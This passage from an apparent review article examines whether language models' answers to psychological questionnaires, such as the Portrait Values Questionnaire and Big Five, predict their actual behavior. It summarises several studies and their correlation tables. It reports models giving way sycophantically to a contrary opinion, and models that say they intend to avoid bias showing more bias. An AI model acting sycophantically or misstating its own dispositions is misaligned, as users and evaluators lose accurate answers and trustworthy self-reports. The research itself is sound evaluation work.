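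The models' answers were nevertheless very stable from one run to the next, so consistent answers don't show that a self-description is accurate. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that nine models gave highly repeatable answers to seven other psychological questionnaires. Those answers were mostly cooperative and kind, but the study didn't compare them with behavior.

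Contreras also gave the models scenarios in which they picked one of four responses. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same habits (average correlation −.07). Part of the gap between self-reports and replies may therefore come from the rating scale rather than from self-description itself.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI judges, such as the one Dong and colleagues used to score agents. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the AI ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of replies from the same models. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges could wrongly conclude that it works. However, the difference was barely significant (p = .04) and appeared for only one of the five habits.

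### When self-reports do predict behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found conditions under which models' self-reports do predict their behavior. They note that broad personality traits predict particular acts weakly in people too. They compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about the exact behavior they would test, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a risky card game. These specific questions come from the theory of planned behavior, which holds that the best predictor of whether a person will do something is their intention to do that specific thing.

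Eleven models did four tasks, one of which was the card game. In a test of sycophancy, each model answered a moral dilemma, read someone else's contrary opinion and answered again. A test of honesty examined whether a model's confidence in its factual answers was justified and how that confidence changed on review. The fourth task measured stereotyped associations.

Kocielnik and colleagues measured correlations within each model. They ran each one under 54 conditions, with different instructions and settings, and tested whether its behavior differed when its answers about its intentions or attitudes differed. They did this with the questions and the task in one conversation, then again in two separate conversations.

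| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of .40 for the first three tasks. The Big Five correlated at most .07 with the same behavior. On stereotypes, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias.

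Users never see the questionnaire, so testing models in a separate conversation is closer to ordinary use. In separate conversations, the relation between questionnaire answers and behavior mostly remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models reported fairly similar intentions about sycophancy whether or not the conversations were separate, but their behavior in one setting did not predict their behavior in the other. The questions apparently influenced how much a model gave way to the contrary opinion. Similarly, reminding people of their values can make them act on those values in a game, but a model in the same conversation has the exact text of the questionnaire and its own answers available.

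The averages also combine models that differed widely. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive relation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations (.65 and .66).

None of this work tested a value questionnaire, but it suggests that the PVQ has two disadvantages for predicting what users will see. Its questions are far more general than "do you intend to flip cards carefully", and developers would normally give it in a separate conversation.

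### Models told which values to hold

Yehudai and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values, and described that value in a sentence or two. The models then completed the 40-item PVQ, the EBQ and three other questionnaires, and played the paired charity game.

To simulate a varied population, the researchers mixed answers given under the ten descriptions. They also added answers from models given no description, because about half of all people have no dominant value. They then correlated values with behavior across these simulated respondents and checked how closely the pattern matched the one in human studies. The match averaged .73 for the EBQ and .78 for the charity game.

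These figures compare two sets of correlations, so they don't mean that values correlated .73 or .78 with behavior. This invented example for the value of power shows the comparison.

| Act | Correlation with power in people | Correlation with power in simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning expensive possessions | .40 | .80 |
| Working late | .10 | .20 |
| Helping a friend move | −.20 | −.40 |

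The match between the two columns is a perfect 1, even though the simulated respondents' values are twice as closely related to their acts. A high match shows that the models reproduce which values go with which acts, but not whether the relations are as strong as in people. The figure for the charity game is also less certain than it looks, because the human pattern comes from only 46 students.

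The models received the same description before each test, and this description connects their stated values with their reported acts. The description for power includes "control or dominance over people and resources", and the EBQ covers manipulating others. A model that understands both can work out how such a person would answer. No money changed hands in the charity game, so the answer there also showed what the model expected a person with that value to choose.

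The models got less from a completed 40-item PVQ than from a sentence naming the main value. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced that description with a PVQ filled in by a model with the assigned value, the average match over all five tests of behavior fell from .59 to .42. For Qwen3 235B, it fell from .56 to .17.

### Why assigned identities changed the questionnaires but not the replies

Song and colleagues also assigned identities to models, but they specified age, gender, politics or education instead of a value. They compared how each identity changed a model's value profile with how real members of that group differ from other people in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means the model's values changed in the same direction as the group's real differences, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite direction.

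| Assigned identity | 40-item PVQ | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | −.03 |

On the PVQ, the models mostly imitated the groups correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. Relative to the spread of values in a typical profile, the models' changes were more than three times as large as the real differences between groups. In the models' replies to users, the average match was close to zero.

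Men and women make up the whole survey sample, so their differences from its average point in exactly opposite directions. A match of −.59 for men therefore means that the male identity moved the replies toward women's values, as the female identity did. The left-wing and right-wing identities also moved the replies in a similar direction. Giving a model any identity seems to have changed its replies in much the same way, and this common effect could hide a smaller difference between the identities. Comparing the male identity directly with the female one, instead of comparing each with a model that had no identity, would remove the common effect.

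Song and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Yehudai and colleagues, because the two studies agree where they used similar measures.

| What the model was told | Answers to questionnaires | Replies to users |
|---|---|---|
| Which value to hold | Resemble human patterns (Yehudai and colleagues) | Not tested in either study |
| Age, gender, politics or education | Mostly resemble human patterns (Song and colleagues) | Don't resemble human patterns (Song and colleagues) |

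In both studies, assigned identities changed questionnaire answers in a humanlike way. However, Yehudai and colleagues used further questionnaire answers as their measure of behavior, and when Song and colleagues looked at replies, the humanlike pattern disappeared. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap between self-reports and behavior when they gave models detailed characters. The characters made the models' self-reports more stable from one conversation to another, but self-reports that had failed to predict a model's behavior in separate conversations still failed to predict it.

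The instructions also differed. An instruction to value benevolence gives a model much more guidance on how to answer someone whose friend has let her down than "You are a male" does. Telling a model which value to hold might therefore affect its replies more than giving it a demographic label. Value instructions did change the decisions of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' web-browsing agents.

To test whether an assigned value affects a model's conversations, researchers could give the model a value, let it answer users freely, and have people who don't know the assignment judge which value each reply favors. If the judges usually identified the assigned value, that would show only that models can follow an instruction about values. Developers who want to know how a model behaves without such an instruction would still have to compare its answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)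 with its free replies to users, with no value assigned in either case.
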